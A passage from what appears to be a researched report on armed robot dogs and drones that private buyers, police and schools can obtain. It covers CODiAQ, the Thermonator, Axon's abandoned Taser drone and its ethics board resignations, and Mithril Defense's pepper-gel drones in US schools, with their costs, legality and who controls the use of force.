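The American system that has come furthest since then is CODiAQ (Controller Operated Direct Action Quadruped), from the Australian-linked company Skyborne Technologies. It carries a shotgun or a 40 mm grenade launcher. Skyborne Technologies (2025) said one person runs it with a handheld controller, software helps with targeting, and operators need only a few days' training. The guns hold little ammunition. Defence sources told White that the launcher might fire up to five rounds and the shotgun up to ten (*US special forces testing lethal Q-UGVs*).

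In May 2026, Skyborne announced that CODiAQ had received a limited safety release from the Pentagon, after the Army tested its safety at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. According to the announcement, carried by HeliOps, the contract is worth $6.5 million and covers 14 robots and 28 weapons, with training and two years of support, or about $464,000 per robot. Skyborne Technologies' *CODiAQ with Modular Weapon Payload* explains that the release lets US special operations units and a foreign ally try the robot in operational tests and in combat. The release is better evidence than a trade-show display because someone other than the maker did the testing. However, the tests were about whether soldiers could safely try the robot, and the next stage should show how well it fights. The government's programme manager planned to deliver the robots and hold live-fire training in October 2026.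 Neither Skyborne nor the Pentagon appears to have announced whether this happened.

Other armies are also still training and experimenting. In November 2026, a brigade of the Chinese army's 78th Group Army practised live fire with remotely controlled robot dogs, according to *机器狗扛枪射击太帅了，机器狗扛枪实弹射击最新画面* (roughly, "Robot dogs shooting guns are so cool..."), a 2026 item on the Chinese portal China.com. The same month, Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reported that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had tested four ground vehicles that together detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats.

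### Who can buy them

| System | Weapon | Who controls fire | Buyers | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPUR | Rifle | Operator does everything | Armed forces | Not public |
| SENTRY on a Vision 60 | Rifle | Software finds targets, operator approves | Known users are US military units | Not public |
| CODiAQ | Shotgun or grenade launcher | Operator, with help from targeting software | Armed forces; Skyborne also sells to police | About $464,000 with support |
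| Thermonator | Flamethrower | Operator with a phone app | The public, in most US states | $8,850 |

SWORD says that SPUR is "not intended for commercial applications" and that a trained service member has to operate it. SWORD could change this policy, but a private buyer would also have to comply with weapons law, including strict US limits on machine guns. The Army's rifle-carrying robots were experiments and were not for sale.

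Such weapons might reach customers outside the armed forces through the police. The market still looks small. CJTTEC's *Quadruped Robots for Law Enforcement Applications*, a guide for American police, notes that police use of robot dogs of any kind is not yet widespread.

Asian suppliers advertise armed models for police more openly. A brochure for Zealquest Asia's *Police Small Quadruped Robot Dog* range lists a net launcher and a six-shot 38 mm launcher among the attachments. *Nexwise showcases quadrupedal UGV* (Mandal, 2026) reports that a Chinese company showed a net-firing robot dog at an arms fair in Kuala Lumpur in April, on a platform that can also carry weapons. A net would suit a private guard better than a rifle, since it might hold a trespasser until someone came. But the brochure and the display show only that companies hope to sell these products, not how often the nets catch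 anyone.

### The Thermonator

The Thermonator is a robot dog with a flamethrower on its back. Throwflame, an Ohio company that makes flamethrowers, released it in April 2024, and Nieberg's *Update the safety brief* reported a price under $10,000. It was still on sale in July 2026 at OpticsPlanet, an ordinary online shop, whose *Throwflame Thermonator Flamethrower* page listed it at $8,850, down from $9,420. The robot weighs 37 pounds, throws flame up to 30 feet and has a one-hour battery. The owner steers it by phone, over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth.

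The Thermonator's sale is legal in most of the US because federal law treats flamethrowers much more lightly than machine guns. According to Xataka On, the federal firearms agency does not consider them firearms, and most states require no permit. California requires a licence for flamethrowers that reach more than 10 feet, as the Thermonator does. Maryland classes flamethrowers as destructive devices, and IoT World Today's *Flamethrowing Robot Dog Goes on Sale* listed it as the only state where consumers could not get the robot at launch. These rules cover possession of a flamethrower and do not give an owner permission to burn a trespasser.

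Throwflame does not appear to have published a sales total for the robot, so it is hard to tell how many people have bought one. OpticsPlanet seems to have sold a few, since two people it labels as verified owners answered questions on its product page in March and April 2026.

Future supply is also uncertain because the US has banned new foreign-made robots. Wide Open Spaces' *Meet the Thermonator* judged from pictures that the Thermonator is built on a Unitree Go2, which is made in China. Ars Technica's *US distributor of China’s most popular humanoid robots pivots after US ban* (2026) reports that RoboStore, which had been Unitree's main North American distributor, now plans to build its own robots on Long Island.

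As a guard, the Thermonator would be bad at almost everything except frightening people. At thirty feet, a trespasser is close enough to throw rocks at it, as the woman with the bolt cutters did to the DroneDog in California. Fire can't be used mildly, and it could easily spread to the warehouse the robot was protecting. The operator has to stay close enough for the phone to connect, or rely on the site's Wi-Fi. Still, unlike with the military robots, a private buyer can order one today and operate it alone, without hiring anyone who might refuse to use it.

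### Armed robot dogs on open marketplaces

Online marketplaces sell many robot dogs but don't seem to sell them with guns. In September 2026, Alibaba's *4 Legged Robot* listings included an unarmed security model with face recognition at about $5,600 to $6,200 and an unarmed model for inspecting power equipment at $10,000.

The idea that anyone can buy an armed robot dog on Alibaba probably comes largely from a 2022 Russian arms fair. Exhibitors there showed a robot dog in a black fabric cover, with an anti-tank rocket launcher on its back, walking back and forth and sitting down. TWZ's *Russia’s Rocket-Toting Robot Dog Is Chinese, For Sale On Alibaba* (2022) identified it as a Unitree consumer model that cost as little as $2,700. The robot was for sale on Alibaba, but the launcher was not. TWZ doubted that the robot could aim the weapon or withstand firing it, and Coffee or Die pointed out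 that the launcher weighed 6 pounds, close to the maximum load of Unitree's Go1.

Shortly before, the Russian-born inventor Alexander Atamanov had shown what looked like another Unitree robot, armed with a submachine gun or its semi-automatic civilian version. His robot is more relevant to private buyers than an army's because it shows that an individual could combine a cheap robot with a gun, though TWZ reports no results for its accuracy or reliability.

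Marketplace rules can keep finished weapons off a site, but they do little to stop customers from arming robots after delivery, since selling an unarmed robot doesn't break the rules. In March 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that the Australian broadcaster ABC had found Chinese suppliers offering attack drones on Alibaba. Alibaba said it "strictly prohibits the sale of military weapons" and removed the listings, but several suppliers told ABC that they didn't much care what customers did with the drones.

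### What a private guard weapon would have to do

Trials of armed robots have so far taken place in easy conditions. In Saudi Arabia the targets didn't move, and in Nanjing the range was only 100 metres. A guard robot would have to work for months in all weathers, mostly with nobody beside it. It would meet people who run, hide or throw things, and others, such as cleaners, who have a legitimate reason to be there. A buyer would want to know how often the robot hits a moving target at night, how often its software picks out the wrong person, and how long it runs between breakdowns. The makers do not appear to have published any of this.

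A robot left outdoors overnight with a loaded weapon would also attract thieves. One strong person could carry off a 37-pound robot, and stealing a heavier one might take two people and a van. Even the K5 robot in New York, which was much heavier and unarmed, needed an officer nearby. Armed robots would be of very little benefit to an owner who had to post guards around them.

Under the CODiAQ contract, the Pentagon paid for training for operators and maintainers and for two years of repairs and support, which gives some idea of what it takes to keep such robots working. A billionaire could easily afford $6.5 million. But if Skyborne would not sell to him, he would have to hire engineers to build and maintain something similar, which would bring back the risk of staff refusal.

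A buyer who only wants to scare trespassers has a much easier job, because someone looking through a fence can't tell whether a robot dog's rifle is accurate or even loaded. The bluff could last for years at a quiet site, but if someone like Pioth kept coming back, the owner would have to decide whether to shoot him.

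## Axon's Taser drone and the resignation of its ethics board

An owner who doesn't want to shoot a trespasser might prefer a drone with a weapon that rarely kills. The best-known plan for one came from Axon, the Arizona company that makes the Taser and is the largest American producer of police body cameras. In June 2022, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones to be stationed inside schools and other public places to stop gunmen. Within days, nine of the twelve members of its ethics board had resigned and Axon had paused the project.

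### The idea and the police pilot

Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, described a Taser-armed drone in his 2019 book *The End of Killing*. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) summarises his scenario, a shooting at a daycare centre. Software listens constantly for gunshots, much as a phone listens for "Hey Siri", and works out where the sound came from. Within a second, a small drone drops from its housing and looks for muzzle flashes. Police then fire its Taser by remote control, and the whole sequence takes two seconds.

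That leaves the police about a second to look at the picture, tell the gunman from a teacher and decide to fire. Nobody could do this reliably, so a person who approved the shot would be trusting the software. Axon's later plan allowed up to a minute.

Axon set up its AI Ethics Board in 2018 with academics, lawyers, activists and people from policing. In its first report, the board said its purpose was to advise the company, "not to formally approve particular products". In 2021, Axon told the board about ION, a planned Taser module that police could attach to a drone or robot. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), written by the nine members who resigned and the Policing Project at New York University's law school, is the fullest account of what followed. It is one side's account, but it gives the arguments both for and against the drone.

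Axon wanted a drone that could carry a Taser close to a person while the officer stayed back. The handheld Taser 7 reaches 25 feet at most, and officers usually have to stand closer to hit reliably. An average person can sprint 21 feet in a second and a half, so an officer facing someone with a knife may reach for a gun instead.

The board considered only a small pilot, in which police would use the drone on armed people whom officers could not safely approach. Several members thought that uses such as crowd control at protests and border patrol did not deserve further discussion. The board then designed the strictest version of the pilot it could. The weapon would stay locked until a supervisor confirmed that firing complied with the rules. The operator would have to be at the scene, normally with a view of both the drone and the suspect. Lawmakers would have to authorise the drones, every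 incident would be recorded on video, and Axon could disable the drones of a customer who misused them.

The board also ruled out letting the drone fire autonomously, including under standing instructions such as an order to fire on every suspect holding a gun. An owner who told his robot to spray anyone who came over the fence would break this rule. An officer with an ordinary Taser can decide alone to fire, but the board's design would have required at least two people to agree to each shot, so the pilot program would have given staff more chances to refuse.

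In May 2022, the board voted 8 to 4 against the pilot despite these safeguards. The four in favour pointed out that American police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year, and thought a trial in a few cities was worth the risk. The eight against accepted that the drone might save lives but did not trust police to follow the rules. The US has about 18,000 police agencies that vary widely in quality, officers rarely pay damages themselves, and many who lose their jobs for misconduct find work at another agency.

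Barry Friedman, the law professor who chaired the meeting, told The Record that everyone understood the case for the drone (*Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid’s school*). Police members had described shootings in their own departments where something like it might have saved a life.

### Uvalde and the announcement

On 24 May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. Police waited more than an hour before entering the classroom and killing him. Smith told the Associated Press that he was "catastrophically disappointed" by the delay, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. He wanted to publicize his idea before people forgot the pain and started to focus on what could go wrong.

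On 2 June, Axon (2022) announced that it had formally begun developing the drone as part of a plan to stop mass shootings. It promised a working proof of concept in 2023 and a full system in 2024. Axon acknowledged in the announcement that most of the board had advised against the police version.

The board had two days' notice, according to a Protocol article quoted in flyingpenguin's *Ethics Shock*. Its members begged Axon to wait, then hurriedly wrote a unanimous statement calling the decision "deeply regrettable". Axon tweeted the statement shortly after its own announcement, and the company's shares rose by nearly 6%.

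### How the system would have worked

The system would have started with security cameras in schools and businesses, which Axon's partner Fusus links to the police. People and AI software would have watched the video for a gunman, and a teacher could also have pressed a panic button. In Smith's book, the sound of gunfire sets off the drone.

*The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022) describes Axon's concept video for the drone. The drone would wait in the ceiling in a case resembling a smoke detector. Once someone raised the alarm, a trained pilot elsewhere would take control and use the school's cameras to find the gunman. The pilot could give him orders through a loudspeaker.

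Targeting software would help the operator aim, but a human would make every decision to use force and accept legal and moral responsibility for it. The drone might carry up to four darts and hit a target up to 40 feet away, according to Smith's answers on Reddit and a Reuters report published by Al Arabiya, *Axon halts Taser drone work* (2022). If the darts failed, the operator could ram the drone into the gunman to distract him. Axon aimed to incapacitate him in less than 60 seconds.

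This is teleoperation with some help from software. The school would have owned the cameras and had armed drones in its ceilings, but police or other emergency responders would have flown and fired the drones. The school would therefore have gained little power of its own to use force, and a head teacher who wanted to use a drone on a disruptive student would have had to persuade the operator.

Almost none of the proposed system existed in June 2022. Smith told the Associated Press that Axon had made computer-generated images of a design and tested internally whether a flying drone could fire Taser darts, but he does not appear to have given the result. Axon had not yet chosen a company to build the drone, and Smith acknowledged that the idea might not work.

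### The resignations and the pause

On 5 June, board member Wael Abd-Almageed told Reuters that he and eight colleagues were resigning. Smith announced the same day that Axon was "pausing work on this project". Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) quotes a longer statement in which he called the school drone "an idea, not a product" and said the delivery date had only been "an expression of what could be possible".

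The nine explained their reasons the next day in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). They objected to surrounding schools with live cameras, which they had warned Axon against for years. They thought the drone had no realistic chance of solving mass shootings and would distract people from better solutions. They also accused Axon of breaking its commitment to consult them, and many felt the company was trading on the tragedies in Uvalde and in Buffalo, New York, where a gunman attacked a supermarket ten days before the Uvalde shooting.

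Mecole Jordan-McBride, a community organiser in Chicago and one of the nine, had voted for the police pilot but resigned over the school plan. She told The Record that the plan "just felt fanciful to me", and she wondered whether Axon meant to put a drone in every school in America.

The board almost certainly had 12 members, though accounts differ. Abd-Almageed gave that figure to Reuters at the time, and the nine members who resigned used it throughout their report, describing the majority in the vote as "eight of the twelve members". The Policing Project's press release, *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), gave 13, as did Police Magazine. Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023) gives 11.

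### Could it have saved lives?

Smith argued that the only workable response to a mass shooter today is another person with a gun, and that a remote operator with a non-lethal weapon would be safer for everyone. The police response in Uvalde partly supports his argument. Officers held back because they thought the classroom was too dangerous to enter, and a drone pilot would not have been in danger.

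But the gunman had barricaded himself in that classroom, so a drone in the corridor could not have reached him. "Drones can't fly through closed doors," Friedman said. Smith suggested that they could travel through vents, and Axon later proposed cutting holes in the doors. Otherwise the school would need a drone in every room, which Friedman thought insane. In Axon's announcement, Smith said he believed that a system to stop a shooter inside a building could cost about as much as fire suppression equipment, or less. That estimate can't be very accurate because the product doesn't exist, and the school would still depend on pilots who could respond within seconds at any hour.

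The Taser may also fail once the drone arrives. It usually needs two darts in the body to complete a circuit, so the drone's four darts allow few misses. Friedman and colleagues point out that mass shooters often wear body armour, which can make the darts useless. They give no figures, but this is a serious weakness in a weapon meant to stop mass shooters.

Axon's best numbers in support of its Taser drone are about police shootings. In 2023, the Jubitz Family Foundation, a shareholder that promotes nonviolence, proposed that Axon stop developing the drones. Axon responded with estimates based on the Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings. It estimated that a better handheld Taser could prevent about 40% of these deaths, that police could have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of the cases, and that the two together could prevent up to 72% of the deaths.

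By these figures, giving drones to police who already had the better Taser would prevent at most another 32% of the deaths, not 57%. That figure assumes a charged drone is nearby and its darts work. Axon did not share the analysis when The Markup asked about it. The estimates still give some reason to think a police drone could save many lives, but they support the pilot the board rejected, not the drones in schools.

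Smith also used the comparison with fire to argue that the drones were needed. He noted that every modern building has equipment to contain fires, which killed 3,500 Americans in 2020, while firearm injuries killed 45,222. But more than half of the firearm deaths were suicides, and mass shootings caused only a tiny share of the rest. Drones in school ceilings would have prevented very few of the firearm deaths at most.

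### Would it have led to more force?

The board worried that police would use force more often if doing so were easy and safe for them. Axon agreed to fund a review of research on ordinary Tasers. The review found only three studies that provided much evidence about cause and effect.

In Chicago, overall use of force rose by 10% after officers got Tasers, with no matching fall in the use of guns. Force incidents decreased after Axon changed its training materials in 2012. In England and Wales, officers used force 23% more often on shifts with Tasers, but the study did not randomise which officers carried them, and the more aggressive ones may have volunteered first. In a Las Vegas study, officers used Tasers in place of more serious force, but this was a training exercise and they knew they were in no danger.

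This is decent evidence that Tasers can increase total force, but weak evidence about drones, because distance could make an operator more or less restrained. Some of the people the operator shocked would die. Amnesty International counted at least 500 deaths after Taser shocks in the US between 2001 and early 2012.

In schools, much would depend on whether the drones were used only against gunmen. Max Isaacs, a lawyer at the Policing Project, told The Record that his group had gathered evidence of police using Tasers on schoolchildren, elderly people and people in handcuffs. Axon's own rules required operators to use as little force as possible and a committee to review every incident. The eight board members who voted against the pilot were not reassured, because they had seen too many similar rules fail.

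The board's objection to the cameras was also well founded. Axon stressed that each camera's owner would choose when to share its video, which would limit what the police could see but not what the school could see. Software meant to spot a gunman before he fires has to watch everyone all day, and a school could use the same video to punish students for minor offences. Friedman and colleagues cite research suggesting that schools often do this, and that Black students are four times as likely as others to attend a school with heavy surveillance.

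The facts behind the complaint that Axon had bypassed the board are mostly undisputed. Smith said that he had not ignored its members and that people could disagree. He was entitled to reject their advice, and he had discussed Taser drones with them for a year. But they had talked only briefly about school shootings and had never evaluated drones in schools, and two days was too little time to start. Smith later acknowledged that Axon's passion for stopping mass shootings "led us to move quickly".

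### Axon's drone business since 2022

Axon remained interested in Taser drones. At a company conference in Las Vegas in January 2023, Smith announced partnerships with several drone makers, and the company repeated that Taser drones in schools were a long way off. In April, Axon said it saw opportunities "on a longer time horizon" for robots with less-lethal weapons.

In July 2023, Axon bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones and small ground robots. Sky-Hero had already developed a distraction device for some of its machines that works like a stun grenade and is as loud as a semi-automatic rifle. The purchase brought Axon closer to a robot that uses force, though a loud noise can't immobilize anyone. That September, a spokesman told The Markup that Axon was still exploring the Taser drone but had nothing for sale. Axon does not seem to have publicly shown the proof of concept it had promised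 for that year.

Axon's drone business has since grown mainly around surveillance and defence against other people's drones. Axon announced that it would buy Dedrone, which detects and counters hostile drones. It also partnered with the American drone maker Skydio to send drones to emergencies ahead of officers (Commercial UAV News, *Axon and Skydio Partner to Deliver Scalable Drone Offering for Public Safety*). Pilots can fly these drones out of sight without posting observers along the route.

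In November 2026, Axon announced a $1.2 billion investment in Skydio after the companies rejected an acquisition (Page, 2026, *Axon invests $1.2B in Skydio after companies reject acquisition*). The deal makes Axon the exclusive distributor of Skydio's drones to public-safety agencies in the US and Canada (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026, *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights*). Axon claims that agencies using the system have cut their response times to priority calls by as much as 65% (Roebuck, 2026, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*), though this is presumably the best result rather than a typical one.

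These drones film emergencies and do not fire Tasers. Axon does not appear to have put an armed version on sale, and it is unclear whether the company is still working on one. Developing one would be much easier to start now than in 2022, when Axon had no drone maker lined up. It sells Tasers to nearly every American police force and can also sell those forces remote-controlled drones that fly to emergencies. The main technical step left for a police version would be to combine the two, but a school version would also need a way to get through doors.

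### What the board could and could not do

The board influenced Axon's decisions while the company wanted its approval. In 2019, Axon followed the board's advice and pledged not to put facial recognition on body cameras. Biometric Update's *Axon increases AI Ethics Board diversity with three new members* also records this pledge. Axon withdrew a tool for collecting social media data after the board objected. Axon could have sold these products, so the advice probably cost it some money.

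The board's vote on the Taser drone had much less effect. Axon announced a more ambitious version less than three weeks later, before the board had explained its reasoning. The resignations had a faster effect, and Axon paused the project three days after announcing it. Axon lost little by pausing, since it had no product and had expected to need two years to make one. But the public dispute probably made a Taser drone harder to sell to schools, and the nine members who resigned published a report with detailed safeguards that lawmakers can use as a starting point.

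Members could resign in protest only once, and after that they no longer saw Axon's plans early. The board disbanded soon afterwards. In September 2022, Axon replaced it with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which an Axon executive vice president leads. The council reviews only "a limited number of early stage products per year", according to Axon's *Our commitment to responsible innovation*. In 2023, Axon would not tell The Markup whether the council was advising on armed drones. The council was still active in April 2025, when Axon (2025) described working with it.

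Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the nine members who resigned, concluded that ethics is useful but "law needs to be a backstop". An advisory board also has no influence over its company's competitors. Members had worried that a Taser drone from Axon would encourage other companies to sell armed drones with fewer safeguards. Axon has not released its drone, but another company now offers schools drones that fire pepper gel.

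## Pepper drones and turrets sold to schools, mines and homes

That company is Mithril Defense, a startup in Austin, Texas, which calls its service Campus Guardian Angel. It keeps small drones in boxes around a school, and if someone starts shooting, pilots in Austin fly them at the shooter. Justin Marston, the chief executive, and Bill King, a retired Navy SEAL, launched the service in December 2023. Marston saw how well cheap drones worked against armed men in Ukraine, and he thinks a less-lethal version would have saved lives in Uvalde.

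Most of Mithril's customers so far are public schools, which are not strictly private buyers. But the company has also shown or tested its drones at private schools. The drones could also be used in a company headquarters or a mansion, since these have corridors and panic buttons too.

### From the alarm to the ramming

The most detailed account of who makes each decision is Campus Guardian Angel's *Master Security Services Agreement* (2025), an unsigned draft contract with the school district of Boerne, near San Antonio. A teacher who sees a man with a gun raises the alarm with a panic button or phone app. Software that spots guns on camera can also raise it, so the process can start without a decision by anyone at the school.

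The alarm goes to a control room in Austin, where staff may then open the school's cameras without the permission they otherwise need from the school. They try to confirm that the threat is real and decide whether to launch the drones, a decision the head teacher cannot veto under the draft. If they judge a launch appropriate, they send the drones out in waves while notifying the police.

The pilots steer using the drones' cameras and a three-dimensional map of the building. According to The Washington Times (2025), the pilots first order the gunman through a loudspeaker to drop his weapon. If he refuses, they use sirens, then pepper balls, then stun grenades, and finally ram him with a drone to knock him down. The drones at Deltona High School in Florida are equipped slightly differently, with sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel, as Roebuck reported in *Could drones stop a school shooter?*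 (2026).

Sources conflict on who may approve this force. The Washington Times reported that only a sworn officer of the school district may authorise any of it, but the draft contains no such rule. It lets the operators in Austin decide whether to use the pepper and distraction devices in emergencies or "perceived emergency circumstances". It allows ramming "if deemed a reasonable use of force at the time", without specifying who decides. The company may have adopted the officer rule later, or may keep it in a separate protocol.

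The rule would be a useful check because the officer works for the district, not for Mithril. But Mithril aims to respond within 5 seconds and confront the gunman within 15, which leaves the officer almost no time to look at the video and answer. Matt Dubnik, a Georgia legislator who supports the drones, says they could protect schools that have no officer on campus. Those schools would need an officer elsewhere who was always ready to answer, or the operators would have to decide for themselves.

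Large teams operate the drones remotely. The Washington Times reported that a 12-person team monitors them around the clock. In Government Technology's *Texas Startup Proposes New Defense Against School Shooters*, Marston described teams of 11, with four pilots, a commander, someone who tracks the gunman, someone who picks the best camera views, and others who talk to teachers, students and parents. Any of them could object to an order, and all would be witnesses. The company records each response and may keep the recording for up to three years.

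Ramming is the most dangerous step. In KSAT's *Boerne ISD bets on high-tech defense* (2025), King said that being hit by a drone at 60 or 70 miles an hour is "not gonna kill you" and compared it to being hit by a baseball bat, though people do die from such blows. Marston was more careful in testimony to a Texas Senate committee. According to Campus Safety's *Highland Park ISD Considers Drones for Active Shooter Prevention*, he called the strike less lethal but said it would cause "significant injury", and that the company would keep sending waves of drones until the gunman was incapacitated or police arrived.

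The drones weigh 4 to 6 pounds. At 60 miles an hour, a 6-pound drone carries about eight times the energy of a baseball pitched at 90, though its plastic frame and propeller guards would absorb some of that. The risk of injury is probably acceptable when the target is a man who is shooting children, but the same blow could kill a small child who ran into the corridor.

### The terms offered to Boerne

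The draft, dated 25 May 2025, gives the company's Texas licence number as "Pending" and doesn't specify the kind of licence. The Texas Occupations Code (*Security Services Contractor License Required; Scope of License*) requires a firm to have a contractor's licence even to offer the services of a guard company or an alarm company. Mithril may well have obtained its licence since the draft was written.

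The liability terms also look unfinished. The company must carry at least $1 million of liability insurance per incident, but the drafter left the note "need to sort through insurance" beside this clause. By November 2025, The Washington Times was reporting cover of up to $5 million for each bystander injured by a stun grenade or pepper round.

Each side would pay for outsiders' claims that result "solely and directly" from its own negligence or wilful misconduct. If a teacher raised a false alarm and a pilot then rammed the wrong student, each side could argue that it was not solely responsible. The company doesn't promise that the system will prevent injury or death, and the district keeps whatever legal immunity it has. An injured student would have no rights under the contract, but could still sue on other grounds.

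In *Spicy Solution or Recipe for Disaster?*, Yona raises the opposite possibility, that students shot at a school without drones might sue it for not having them. If courts accepted that argument, schools would have a strong reason to buy the drones whether or not they worked. Yona also mentions an unconfirmed account that someone discussed adding Tasers and pellet guns, but the school refused because the weapons might hit the wrong person.

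The company would keep ownership of the drones and their software, could delete the software remotely when the contract ended, and wouldn't let the school repair anything without written consent. The system also depends on a good internet connection. Service can stop without notice during riots or natural disasters that make monitoring or an emergency response impractical, so a bunker owner on these terms could lose the use of his drones in an emergency, when he would most want them.

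Boerne ISD may never have signed the agreement. Its trustees approved it 7–0 on 16 June 2025 but left the superintendent to negotiate and sign the final version, according to the district's *Minutes of Regular Meeting* (2025). The accompanying *Agenda Item* (2025) described the project as a proof of concept at one campus. In October, KSAT reported that the district's lawyers had given their approval and that installation would follow later that school year.

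But Community Impact reported in January 2026 that the district had not signed an agreement, and The Boerne Star (2026) reported that it had no official timeline. In March, a spokesperson said there was no financial contract to install the system after testing, according to The Texas Tribune's *Photos* (2026). The draft is therefore good evidence of the terms Mithril wanted in 2025, but weaker evidence of those that now apply in other states.

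### Nine schools in three states

As of July 2026, at least nine schools (three in Florida, five in Georgia and one in Colorado) were due to have pepper-spraying drones, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters*. The first was Deltona High School, which has about 1,700 students. It planned to install 39 drones, according to *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026).

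Installation took longer than the company had hoped. The Texas Tribune reported that the three Florida systems should be running by the end of March, but WTXL's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* reported that workers were still finishing them when students returned in August. Georgia had not decided on its five schools by July.

An earlier Washington Times article, from November 2025, gave much higher numbers, describing a pilot programme with 500 drones at "dozens" of schools in Colorado, Florida, Texas and Washington, D.C. But the article gives details only of tests at four schools in Texas and one in Washington, a demonstration at a school in Colorado, and three Florida districts with state money to take part. By the following March, the company had given only 25 demonstrations nationwide. The count of "dozens" probably includes schools that had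 only a demonstration or a short trial.

State governments are paying for nearly all of the permanent systems. Florida approved $557,000 for its three schools and another $564,000 for the next school year, and Georgia approved roughly $500,000 to $550,000. Federal school safety grants generally don't cover drones, but in May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee said the Justice Department should let schools spend some of that money on American-made, non-lethal drones.

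The exception is John Adams Academy, a new charter school in Sterling Ranch, Colorado. Kiowa County Press' *Colorado school has pepper spray drones for mass shooting response* reports that the school's system is privately funded and will cost roughly $200,000 over four years. KOAA reported that the school went ahead with the drones even though county leaders did not hold an expected vote on $200,000 for its security. The school is public, but its case shows that a single institution can get an armed drone system without waiting for a state programme.

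### What one school would pay

Reports differ on how fast the drones fly and what they cost. Some of the differences in speed can be explained by location, since a pilot can fly faster across a car park than down a corridor. The prices seem to have changed over time.

| Date | Source | Speed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Government Technology | 30–50 mph indoors, 100 mph outdoors | $15,000 for a box of six, plus $4 per student per month |
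| October 2025 | KSAT | 60–70 mph when ramming | Not given |
| November 2025 | The Washington Times | Up to 70 mph | About $9,000 for a box of three |
| January 2026 | The Boerne Star | Up to 40 mph in a hallway | Not given |
| March 2026 | The Texas Tribune | Up to 50 mph indoors | About $8 per student per month, including installation |
| May 2026 | Blad | Not given | 50 cents per square foot per year, or 25 cents if the school buys the equipment |
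| July 2026 | The Philadelphia Inquirer | 60 mph when ramming | Not given |

At the March 2026 price, a school with 1,700 students would pay $163,200 for a year. The price per square foot that Marston quoted in May gives the same total for a building of about 326,000 square feet, a plausible size for a high school with that many students.

The yearly cost would be lower at 2025 prices. The monthly fees would total $81,600 a year, and seven boxes, enough to hold 39 drones, would cost $105,000. Campus Safety reported that each drone should last about five years. Spread over that time, the boxes add $21,000 a year, for a total of $102,600 a year. The newer price is 59% higher, but it also covers installation.

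Marguerite Roza, an education finance professor at Georgetown University, told The Washington Times that the system appeared to cost about $20 per student per year, compared with an average of $220 for a full-time security officer. The $20 figure looks too low, because even the old fee of $4 a month comes to $48 a year. The $220 figure can't apply to a school as big as Deltona, where one officer would then cost $374,000 a year.

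The drones would cost $163,200, about as much as four private guards on average American pay. They could be a better bargain at a small school because the company would charge per student, while a guard would need a full salary.

### Staged shootings and a missing real one

Nobody had used the drones against a real gunman by July 2026, and there seem to be no reports of it since. The evidence comes from demonstrations. At the first school demonstration, in 2024, three special forces soldiers played the attackers, and Marston says waves of drones could overwhelm even them. In January 2026, police and other emergency workers joined a drill at Champion High School in Boerne while the students were on holiday. Drones searched rooms, carried medical supplies to actors and confronted a pretend gunman.

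The drills are decent evidence that good pilots can fly quickly through a school and hit somebody, but much weaker evidence that they could stop a massacre, because the company ran the drills and there were no crowds of frightened students in the corridors. School safety experts told Education Week (2026) that real shootings are far less predictable than staged ones.

Michael Dorn, a consultant and expert witness in trials about school shootings, told Blad that the drones are designed around assumptions that don't match real attacks. Gunmen move fast, and several teachers may press their buttons at once from different rooms. The gunman may have moved by the time anyone works out where he is. Dorn also thinks that expensive technology distracts schools from lockdown practice, staff training and supervision of the hallways where fights happen.

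Marston replied that the response team can speak directly to the teachers who raised the alarm, and that the teachers can help it find the gunman. That would work if they could see him and dared to talk. With 39 drones spread around a building, finding the gunman within the 15 seconds may be harder than flying to him.

Doors are a bigger problem, because Mithril's drones, like the one Axon proposed, can't get through a closed door unless someone opens it. A lance on the drone can break ordinary windows but not those with ballistic film, so a school that has strengthened its windows against gunmen will also have made it harder for the drones to get in. Marston says that in Uvalde his pilots would have confronted the gunman in the car park. They might have, because the gunman spent several minutes outside before he entered the school, but somebody would have had to raise the alarm almost immediately.

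Curtis Lavarello of the School Safety Advocacy Council worries that a pilot might mistake a fleeing student or a police officer for the gunman, especially after a false alarm. Laura Carno, who helps train school staff to use guns in a crisis, accepts that any distraction is better than nothing but points out that a killer can keep shooting through it. Pilots who wait until they are sure of their target will hit fewer innocent people but give the gunman longer to shoot.

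Marston compares the drones to sprinklers, which once seemed strange in schools and have helped make fire deaths there very rare. He agrees that schools also need officers, training and violence prevention, but says he would not send his children to a school that had every other fire precaution but no sprinklers. However, much more is known about sprinklers, which have put out many real fires, and a sprinkler that goes off by mistake only gets people wet.

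The state trials probably won't show whether the drones work in a real shooting. The Washington Post has counted 435 school shootings since the Columbine massacre in 1999, or about 16 a year, and the US has roughly 100,000 public schools. At that rate, a group of nine schools would have a shooting about once in 700 years. Even if these schools faced ten times the average risk, the trials would almost certainly end without one.

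Florida plans to count violent incidents at its schools, measure response times, and ask parents, students and staff whether they feel safer. The count will provide little evidence about shootings, but the trial could produce useful evidence about false alarms and accidents. That evidence would matter more to a private buyer than evidence about shootings, because the buyer's guards deal with false alarms much more often than with gunmen.

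### Strikers

A school gunman is about the easiest target to justify. He is trying to kill people, so almost any force that might stop him is reasonable, and the school has no other dispute with him. Mithril already allows for slightly less extreme cases. Marston told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the drones wouldn't break up a schoolyard fight but could respond if a student pulled a knife.

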